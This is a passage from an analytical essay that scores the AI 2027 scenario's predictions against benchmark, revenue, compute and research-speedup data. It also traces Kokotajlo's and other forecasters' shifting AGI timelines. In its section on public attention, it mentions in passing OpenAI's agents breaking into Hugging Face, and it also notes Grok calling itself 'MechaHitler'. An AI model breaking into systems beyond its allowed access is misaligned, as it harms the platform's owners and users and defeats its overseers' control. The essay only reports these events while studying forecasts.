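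This is a good reason, and it led them to a less flattering headline. But they were grading their own work, and the choice of average alone moves the score from 58% to 84%. They published a spreadsheet with every prediction and its resolution, so readers can recalculate the score with a different weighting. They still chose which predictions to count, how to group them, and what value to enter when nobody had measured the real one.

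### Benchmarks

The clearest early miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems. In the scenario, agents reach 85% by mid-2025, up from about 72%. The best score that Lifland and Kokotajlo counted was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey were also too optimistic about the test, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the real figure was 81%.

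*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside assessment posted on LessWrong in October 2025, was more favorable. It compared the scenario's two benchmark predictions for August with the best scores available by early October, and concluded that the predictions were accurate but about a month late. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified. On OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, the scenario predicted 65%. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62%, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70%, roughly a skilled person's score, on 3 October.

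Commenters disputed almost every step. The scenario referred to the original OSWorld, while the new scores came from a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. The author replied that the revision mainly fixed bugs and that some models had scored higher on it and others lower. The 82% also came from letting the model make several attempts and having a second system choose among them. Opus 4.1 had already scored 80% with that method in August, well above the 74.5% in the February grading.

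One commenter accepted the higher scores but still found progress a third slower than the scenario implied. The models had gained 12 points in six months, or 2 a month, while the scenario implied 15 points in five months, or 3 a month. Using other scores and time periods, the commenter got shortfalls of 46% and more than 60%. The estimate also depends on the date assumed for the prediction. Late September is six months after publication, so progress was at about 83% of the predicted pace if the prediction was for the end of August and 67% if it was for the beginning.

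Over so short a period, a one-month delay is nearly the same result as a one-third shortfall, although it sounds much smaller. Another objection in the comments seems more important. The predictions for 2025 were not considered radical when *AI 2027* came out, and even a committed sceptic would probably not have expected a much larger error. Astral Codex Ten made a similar point when it linked to the check, noting that success in predicting benchmark trends is little evidence that the later predictions are right.

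### Time horizons

*AI 2027* had two different published predictions for METR's time horizons, which produced two very different scores. The horizon at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph on the *AI 2027* website. Most readers saw the graph, but the model run is the better test of the reasoning behind the forecast.

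The predictions of the April 2025 model and its December 2025 successor also get further apart with time. With both set to the scenario's speed, a run of the April model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks for the end of 2026, while a trajectory from the December model gives about a year. Because these differ by a factor of about 17, a two-month horizon at that point would be well ahead of the first prediction and well behind the second.

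METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario's task lengths with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's task lengths grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implies.

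Naam's figures seriously challenge the idea that agents are nearly on schedule, but the size of the gap is uncertain. He found that even horizons inferred from current benchmark results were 33 to 41 times the companies' figures, so much of the factor of 111 comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and everyday work. Redwood Research estimated that difference at only a factor of two or three, although it used the 50% success rate.

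### Revenue and compute

*AI 2027* was unusually accurate about revenue. It predicted that the leading company would earn $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

In February the graders combined revenue and valuations into one category, which scored 80%. If that is a simple average with the 44% for valuations, revenue alone scored about 116%. By the spring of 2026 Lifland thought valuations had roughly caught up with the trend and were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April, although he relied partly on private share markets. A reader who counted only the official figures from funding rounds thought the leading company would take until the end of June to reach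 that level.

Compute growth was also mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest training run. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains a public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 operations by late 2025. The largest known run in 2026 used about half as much, though companies disclose too little to rule out a bigger one. Companies were apparently getting chips roughly as predicted but not using them for a single run as large as Agent-0's.

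### How much AI speeds up research

The lowest score in February was for AI software R&D uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The rest of the story depends on this speed-up, but its pace was only 17%.

A blogger who reviewed the scenario a few months later argued that the 65% headline figure mostly reflected measures with no direct connection to AI's usefulness in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. In the blogger's view, the most important part of the forecast was far behind, and easier measures had raised the average.

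Kokotajlo replied that revenue is quite directly related to real-world ability, and that it had kept growing since February and was now above the scenario's figure. He also thought readers could easily misunderstand the 17%. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, they believed AI was already speeding up research noticeably. METR then published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and the team lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had assumed for the start of the story. According to Kokotajlo, the speedup had grown at roughly the expected rate, but from a lower starting point.

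The arithmetic supports him on this. A pace of 17% after nine months means that uplift at the end of 2025 had reached the level the scenario predicted for about a month and a half in, so it was about seven and a half months behind. The delay will stay the same if uplift grows at the predicted rate from then on, but it will increase every year if progress really is running at 17% of the predicted speed.

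The critic added corrections to the review but did not accept that revenue settled the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year by then, which is extraordinary for such a new technology but low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores suggest. The critic took this as a sign that companies still have trouble putting AI to use.

Kokotajlo's reply about revenue answers the charge that the 65% contained nothing about real use. It does not show that AI was speeding up research, since a company can earn a lot from AI that writes code for customers while its own research moves at nearly the old pace. Nor did anyone have a reliable measurement of uplift to compare with the prediction. Lifland called the value an educated guess. In August Kokotajlo put the speed-up of coding at about 2, with evidence that ranged from 1.04 in a METR study, which METR thought was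 biased downwards, to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. (In November METR produced an estimate that put AI-driven acceleration ahead of the scenario.)

The low score also pulled the average down. For example, four categories at 80% and one at 17% have a mean of 67%. The critic was right that the weakness in uplift doesn't show in the headline figure, but that figure would have been higher without uplift, so it is hard to claim that the authors chose their measures to look good.

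### Public attention and the August regrading

By August, the prediction about public attention to AI had the worst score. The authors had tied it to a particular survey, which showed no progress at all. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before.

A LessWrong commenter distrusted that impression because people who work on AI mostly meet others who are interested in it. As evidence of public indifference, the commenter said that most people had not heard about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and that most of those who had heard dismissed it as hype. One of the authors agreed that readers should trust the chosen survey over the team's feelings, but noted that *AI 2027* depicts the public as paying far less attention than it should.

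Another question in the discussion was why the calculation included this category. AI does not improve faster or slower because the public knows about it. Public attention is a fair test of the scenario but a poor way to estimate when AI will automate coding, and the author who replied thought they perhaps should have left it out. Leaving it out would have raised the pace and made the implied dates earlier.

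The August figure of 70–90% is not directly comparable with February's 65% because the grading method changed. Lifland and colleagues dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included a large error on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had been mostly accurate. They stopped grading the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data. They also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and companies' internal models. Revenue and valuations had improved since February, so some of the rise is real, but the changes in method may account for part of it.

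### Events in the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the 2025 text almost sentence by sentence, and judged most of it correct. Companies did advertise agents as personal assistants. OpenAI, for example, introduced ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip. Few people used these assistants, but coding agents did much better, and by September Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought coding agents had perhaps been slightly more reliable than predicted, and that fewer people than predicted instructed them through Slack or Teams.

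Some of the correct statements deserve little credit. AI 2027 describes companies writing a document of rules for their models, but the authors acknowledge that companies were already doing this in April 2025. Other statements are correct only on a generous reading. In the scenario, the late-2025 model can help terrorists design biological weapons, and the authors marked this as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models into higher risk categories. A reader objected that the companies had acted as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which is much weaker than showing that a model could help a terrorist succeed.

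In the scenario, ordinary use also produces no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as only a possible counterexample, because users had partly provoked it and a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked.

The race between companies was closer than in AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the real lead was at most two months. A reader added that customers seemed to get new models only about a month after the developers did, whereas OpenBrain in the scenario keeps its best model to itself for much longer. The AI Futures Project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this.

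A few months later Anthropic did hold back a model, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the scenario with events up to that month. In the scenario, OpenBrain first keeps a model internal in January 2027, nine months after Anthropic's restriction. Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the model's hacking ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The scenario gives almost the same explanation for Agent-1's hacking ability in late 2025.

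FutureSearch's political parallels are looser. In the scenario's May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. Both involve the government, security and distrust of people who worry about safety, but a grader who had written down the prediction in advance would hardly have counted the Anthropic dispute as fulfilling it. FutureSearch admits that it cannot measure how many details of the story were right. Its staff contributed to the original timeline forecast, though they had found the scenario far-fetched.

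In August, Lifland and colleagues called the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They judged the next section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In it, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power. Lifland and his colleagues are not China experts, but thought they would have heard if this had happened. FutureSearch had already noticed in April that China was largely missing from events.

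Two smaller claims about China held up better. The scenario puts Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's. One version of the August post gave the real gap as seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and another gave it as four. The scenario also gives China 12% of the world's AI computing power, which the authors still found reasonable, though they had no good estimate of the real share.

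AI 2027 has OpenBrain reaching security level SL3, which means protection against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, by mid-2026. It is unclear how AI agents fit into that scale, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against them, so the authors doubted that either company deserved the label. The companies might do better if the test covered only theft of their models.

### From a pace to a date

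To turn the pace into a forecast, the AI Futures Project stretches the scenario's calendar. It places automated coding at the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years after the scenario's start in April 2025 (2025.25 in decimal years). If reality runs at a constant pace *p*, the date is

2025.25 + 1.75 / *p*.

At 75%, this gives 2025.25 + 2.33 = 2027.58, or around the beginning of August 2027. At 60%, it gives 2028.17, or early March 2028.

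| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest February average by category | April 2028 |
| 65% | February headline | December 2027 |
| 70% | Low end of the August range | October 2027 |
| 75% | July note | August 2027 |
| 84% | February median over individual predictions | May 2027 |
| 90% | High end of the August range | March 2027 |

The disagreement over averages therefore moves the date by about a year. Counting from March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story, would also move the result for a 75% pace to roughly November. Counting from January is a defensible judgment, since the Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

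The formula can be badly wrong when a number starts from the wrong level, as with the research speed-up. A pace of 17% would put automated coding in 2035, but if the speed-up is seven and a half months late and growing as predicted, automated coding would arrive in August 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow because they thought companies would be unable to keep increasing training compute and research staff so quickly. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, its year of takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After adjusting for slower growth with their December 2025 model, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Accordingly, in April 2026 the AI Futures Project said that a 65% pace implied an Automated Coder in 2028.

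Progress should also speed up as automated coding approaches, because AI will contribute more to research. The December model leaves out the possibility that AI will also improve chip design, which would shorten the takeoff. The scenario already includes a great deal of acceleration, and results from 2025, when AI contributed little, cannot show whether the real acceleration will be stronger or weaker. The authors expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident about whether a takeoff would happen in 2027.

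A pace below 100% was also likely from the start. A LessWrong commenter explained that a writer who always picks the most likely time for the next step will tend to produce a story that runs too fast. A step that goes well can save only a little time, because its duration cannot fall below zero, but one that goes badly can add years. Lifland replied that the team had not followed this procedure strictly. His own median of 2030 for a superhuman coder would correspond to a constant pace of just under 40%, and the first year and a half went considerably faster. A forecaster can expect a fast start and still think the last steps will take years, so the faster pace does not show that 2030 was too late.

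Todd found that most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction over a similar period. Company leaders were the main exception. He calculated that readers should have assumed that whatever these leaders predicted would happen in six months would take six to 18 months. That is 33–100% of the predicted pace, a range that includes every grading of *AI 2027*.

In August, Kokotajlo gave the grading little weight in his own forecast. The 75% pace agreed fairly well with the results of his three other methods, and it led him to move his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier.

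## His stated median dates since 2018, beside other forecasters'

*AI 2027* is one of many forecasts Kokotajlo has made. In early 2026, his colleague Lifland compiled a list for the AI Futures Project of Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018, drawn from his old public statements. Lifland found no earlier numbers.

| Forecast made | Median | Basis of the figure, and reasons where known |
|---|---|---|
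| 2018 | about 2070 | Inferred later from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Inferred later from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Something like 50%" for a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI, as he recalled afterwards |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | AGI, as he recalled afterwards |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI, after he had joined OpenAI |
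| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2024 | 2027 | 50% chance of AGI in about three years |
| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI; the "benchmarks and gaps" model persuaded him |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI, after a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | AGI; progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
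| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI, after the release of the AI Futures Model |

The first two figures are the least reliable because Lifland guessed them from probabilities Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. The median implied by those probabilities depends on the shape of the rest of the distribution. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it had not already arrived, a 30% chance by 2040 would put the median at about 2060, and a 40% chance would put it at about 2047.

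The event being forecast also differs from row to row. Kokotajlo used "point of no return" to mean the moment after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. That could come before AGI, so his AGI median in November 2020 was probably somewhat later than 2030. A one-year difference between neighbouring rows may come from a difference in the event rather than a change of mind.

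The fall from 2050 to 2030 is too big to explain that way. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate with Ajeya Cotra and others from November 2023, Kokotajlo said he first researched the subject and formed an independent view in 2020. He compared about half a dozen methods, including polls of AI scientists and extrapolation of world economic growth, and preferred Cotra's. Her method is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then when someone will be able to afford it.

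Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He expected AI to learn mainly from very short tasks, such as predicting the next piece of text, with only a small amount of training on long ones. Cotra had originally given more weight to long tasks, which take far more computation to train on. By 2023 she largely agreed with him. She considered him one of a few people whose recorded views in 2020 had been more correct than hers about how developers would build such an AI and how fast progress would be.

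The reason the median fell from 2029 to 2027 in 2022 is less clear. Lifland connects the change with Kokotajlo's arrival at OpenAI late that year, which would suggest that he learned something inside the company. But in a comment that Lifland quotes, Kokotajlo says he joined in early 2022, when his median was 2029. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so public events could also explain the change.

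### The moves since he left OpenAI

Kokotajlo moved his median earlier in this series only before he left OpenAI in April 2024. He kept it at 2027 for about ten more months, then moved it later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, by almost three and a half years in total.

Lifland and Jurkovic's model of missing abilities prompted Kokotajlo's February move, but he suspected that he found it convincing because of events such as the "pretraining slowdown", in which companies gained less than before from training larger models on more text. The same work had moved Lifland in the opposite direction. Early versions gave sooner dates than he had expected, and in December 2024 he moved his median from 2035 to 2032. His and Kokotajlo's medians were eight years apart in mid-2024 and four years apart by February 2025.

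The August move followed a conversation with Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt had explained his own change of mind in Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025 he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress, perhaps taking METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress did speed up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But the big jump he had considered plausible did not come.

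Greenblatt therefore lowered his probability that AI could automate all of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Kokotajlo said he agreed with the direction of this argument but had different numbers. He gave about a 35% chance, compared with Greenblatt's 10% or 15%, that time horizons would grow at least twice as fast as Greenblatt expected before AI could reliably do month-long tasks. Greenblatt also thought automating research engineering would take roughly two more years after AI reached that level.

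The disappointment of 2025 moved Kokotajlo's median much further than Greenblatt's, partly because of arithmetic. Greenblatt took ten percentage points away from the years before 2029, but the loss was only five points around 2033, where his median was, so his median moved to somewhat after the start of 2033. Kokotajlo's median was in 2028, one of the years that now looked less likely, so a similar loss of probability would push it back a long way. Bad news about the next few years will generally make a forecaster with an early median seem more changeable than one with a late median.

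In September 2025, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his median was 2029. He remained confident about the longer run, giving an 80–90% chance of AGI within ten years. In November he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and in January 2026 he gave December 2030. The move from November to January may hardly be a change, because December 2030 is also "around 2030", though Lifland treats a bare "2030" as the middle of that year.

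### How to judge a run of revisions

A forecaster who never changed a forecast would be ignoring the evidence, so a revision is not a fault in itself. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) gives a common test: "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." A Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities in proportion to the evidence, already has a reason to be less confident today if they expect to be less confident next month.

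Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI before 2030. Next year will bring either good news, which would raise the figure to 50%, or bad news, which would lower it to 30%. If the two are equally likely, the average is 40% and the forecast is consistent. If the forecaster thinks bad news is 70% likely, the average is

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%,

and the forecast today should be 36%.

Strictly, the average change has to be zero, but its direction can be predictable. A forecaster might expect a 90% chance of an uneventful few months, which would lower the probability by one point, and a 10% chance of a breakthrough, which would raise it by nine. Those changes average zero, even though nine revisions in ten will go down. Several small delays in a row can therefore be reasonable if the forecaster was also allowing for a large jump the other way.

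The test also applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI before 2030, and not to a median, which drifts later for as long as the event doesn't happen. Someone who gives AGI a 14% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't already, has a median about 4.5 years away. After ten years without AGI, the median will still be about 4.5 years away, so the stated date will have slipped by ten years without any change of mind. If forecasters expect the yearly chance to rise as AI improves, their date slips by less than a year each year. It slips by more than a year only if they expect the chance to fall.

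Kokotajlo mostly reasons from trends that approach a threshold, which implies that the chance of AGI arriving rises over time. A forecaster who learns nothing else should still move his median later as time passes without AGI, but with a rising chance, this effect should have moved Kokotajlo's median by less than a year during 2025. It moved by almost three and a half years, so most of the change was a real change of mind. From December 2022 to January 2025, he kept saying 2027 even though two years had passed without AGI, so he must have taken the news in that period as slight evidence for earlier AGI.

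The table contains eight changes of median, four towards earlier dates and then four towards later ones. Someone who always guessed that Kokotajlo's next change would go the same way as his last would have been right six times out of seven. If the direction of each change were a coin toss, a sequence with no more than one reversal would occur about 6% of the time. A forecaster who reacts too little to each piece of evidence, and so has to catch up in several steps, would produce a record like this.

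The case for habitual underreaction is weaker than that calculation makes it look. Two of the early figures are Lifland's inferences, one is about a different event, and the last step may be due to rounding, which leaves very few clear moves. Each move in 2025 also had its own stated reason, and the next one, in April 2026, went the other way. The 2025 moves are consistent with underreaction, but there are too few of them to show a habit.

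### The same dates as years remaining

Subtracting the date of each forecast from its median gives the time Kokotajlo thought was left. When a date is given only as a year, these figures use the middle of that year, as Lifland does, so they could be off by up to half a year.

| Forecast made | Median | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9.6 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 7.9 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
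| January 2024 | 2027 | 3.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the time he thought was left fell from 4.5 years to 2.5. During 2025 it doubled, and by January 2026 he thought AGI was slightly further away than he had three years earlier, when ChatGPT was new. That is a larger correction than the change in his median from 2027 to 2030 suggests. He could still believe that AI had improved enormously, since he might have learned that AGI required more progress than he had thought.

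People often complain that AGI is always the same number of years away. Some readers of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected this of forecasts by company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and another reader disagreed. Kokotajlo's record seems to fit the complaint if one compares December 2022 with January 2026, but not if one starts in November 2020. His median is in 2030 at both ends of that longer period, and the time left falls from 9.6 years to 4.9, as it should when a forecast is stable. The comparison is rough because the 2020 forecast was for a different event, but it shows how much the starting point matters.

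As of December 2026, none of these median dates had arrived, and he and his colleagues had returned to 2027, the earliest year he ever gave. It is too early to say whether the 2025 revisions made his forecast better or worse.

### Lifland and the 2023 debate

Lifland's medians changed far more than Kokotajlo's, mostly in Kokotajlo's direction.

| Forecast made | Lifland | Kokotajlo at the time | Lifland's reason |
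|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 2029 | Thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 2029 | Had badly underestimated progress on mathematics and general knowledge tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 2027 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 2027 | Partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 2027 | Early model results and high RE-Bench scores |
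| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 | The finished *AI 2027* models |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 2028 | Corrections to those models, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 | Intermediate results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | December 2030 | The model's results, with his own adjustments |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier, while Kokotajlo's moved by one year. This counts in Kokotajlo's favour, since Lifland usually changed his mind because AI did better than he had expected. The check is not completely independent, because Lifland admits that the people he spent time with had some influence on him in 2024. After two moves to later dates, Lifland's median in January 2026 was still about 25 years earlier than in 2021.

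The forecasters in the 2023 debate were even further apart. They estimated how long it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote that year. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's was 13, and that of Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, was 40. Erdil agreed that estimates based on computing power deserved a lot of weight, but gave only a 50% chance that they captured most of what mattered. If they didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

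Erdil also thought that Kokotajlo left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo replied that the law does not apply to extrapolating a trend, since nobody halves the slope of the steady historical improvement in computer chips to allow for unexpected problems.

He conceded a related mistake to Cotra. He had assumed that at least one company would pursue the fastest way to AGI "with gusto", but the companies had been slower and less determined than that. He called this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, and thought it pushed his dates back by a few years. His 2025 revisions make Erdil's warning look better than it did at the time. In a later comment under *AI Timelines*, a reviewer also judged Kokotajlo somewhat too aggressive about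 2024, but found that AI was progressing substantially faster than in the median future Erdil had described.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported a median of 2047 from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Kokotajlo's 2025 revision is small by comparison in years, but not as a share of the time he thought was left.

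### The general move to later dates in 2025

In 2025, Kokotajlo and many other forecasters changed their forecasts to later dates. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reported that the Metaculus forecast for AGI went from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033.

| Forecaster | Start of 2025 | January 2026 | Move | Years left, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
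| Kokotajlo | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.4 years | 2.5 and 4.9 |
| Lifland | 2032 | January 2035 | 2.5 years | 7.5 and 9.0 |
| Metaculus | July 2031 | November 2033 | 2.3 years | 6.5 and 7.8 |

Kokotajlo's date moved about a year more than the other two. The proportional difference is much larger, because he doubled the time left while they each added about a fifth. The Metaculus question has different criteria, including some robotic ability and a public announcement, so the change in its date is more informative here than the date itself.

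Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded his explanation at the end of January 2026. The first reasoning models had raised hopes that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work, where answers are hard to check. The models got much better at mathematics and code, but this did not teach them to book a flight or organise an event. More than two thirds of their improvement also seemed to come from longer thinking time. Going from no thinking time to a minute was practical, but there were not enough chips to multiply it by ten or a hundred again.

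The training also took a lot of computing power, because a model makes a huge number of attempts at a hard problem and learns little from each one beyond whether the answer was right. Wiblin cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that this kind of training might be only a millionth as efficient, per unit of computing power, as learning to predict text. Older doubts also became more prominent, such as the inability of AI models to keep learning on the job as a new employee does.

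Wiblin was not very confident in this explanation, because companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method ran out. His doubts were justified. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July, Wiblin (2026) called the earlier episode possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published." Programmers had started using Claude Opus 4.5 in December and found that agents could now complete substantial projects. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning, and he now thought longer thinking time had contributed less to progress than people had believed.

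FutureSearch compared 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and itself, and found the same reversals. Most moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 only Todd moved earlier, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and others moved later. Everyone who published a change between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The comparison is approximate because it groups the forecasts into four periods and some of the forecasters defined AGI differently.

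Kokotajlo's run of delays looks less like a personal failing because other forecasters' dates moved with his. Forecasters who follow the same news tend to revise their dates in the same direction, and most of them seemed to find the news of 2025 disappointing. But they also read each other's forecasts. By December 2026 the forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 29 April 2030, about three and a half years earlier than in January, and the question's page listed the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors pointing to an earlier date. Agreement between Kokotajlo and the crowd is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if neither had seen the other's forecast.

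### Anthropic's date and Greenblatt's 6%

Anthropic gave an earlier date than Kokotajlo. In March 2025, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that it still held roughly this view.

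Anthropic describes powerful AI as more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the Redwood post, written in the autumn of 2025, Greenblatt turned this description into a testable prediction. At a minimum, AI should be able to do AI research with virtually no human help, about as fast as people would otherwise do it. It should also be able to do most remote scientific research and most remote office jobs. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027.

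Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true. To see what it would require, he compressed the remaining events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time. On that schedule, AI speeds up research engineers by 1.8 times in March 2026 and about 5 times in September, and research engineering is fully automated by December. METR's trend implied far less progress by the end of 2026, with a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate and three hours at 80%. Greenblatt thought that only a major breakthrough could close the gap, and that breakthroughs of that size happened about once a decade.

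Todd reports that models reached three-hour tasks at 80% reliability in April 2026, eight months earlier than the trend implied. Greenblatt's main argument for such a low probability therefore relied on an extrapolation that was too slow. The faster progress does not make Anthropic's date likely, though, because an AI that can do three-hour test tasks is still far from doing all of a company's research engineering.

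Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by the date Anthropic named, and assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. If it does not arrive by then, the evidence will favour his estimate by 94 to 50, or a little less than two to one. If it does, the evidence will favour Anthropic's by more than eight to one. He likewise wrote that a single miss should not change people's views very much. He gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but wished it had also made predictions for the intervening months.

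Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Greenblatt believed this had not happened, though the answer depends on which code one counts. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that, by Anthropic's account, Claude was writing 80% of the company's code.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with his own published predictions, a survey of AI researchers, and forecasts from LEAP, a panel that asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. He had joined the panel in August 2025.

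| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, more than most expected | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above other groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
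| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Every group except company leaders mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the public were furthest behind. Todd also underestimated progress in his two clear misses. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then stayed on the new trend. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may have been too high.

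Todd did not score Kokotajlo's group in this way, but he used *AI 2027* as a comparison and called it one of the most accurate forecasts. He cited the project's own August estimate of 70–90% for its overall pace, so his praise is not an independent grading. He compared one figure himself. The scenario has the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd did not score anyone's median date for AGI, including Kokotajlo's.

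*AI 2027* shows its authors' modal year, while the other forecasts were medians, so Kokotajlo's median from the same month would be a fairer comparison. The scenario reaches human-level AI in mid-2027, about 2.25 years after publication, while his median of 2028 was about 3.25 years away. Reaching human-level AI by that median would require roughly 70% of the scenario's pace, the bottom of the range the project later measured. Reaching it by his median of December 2030 would require about 40%. The calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, and real progress may not be constant, so it doesn't establish that 2028 was the better forecast. By this calculation, though, AI's progress up to August 2026 was at least as fast as the 2028 median required.

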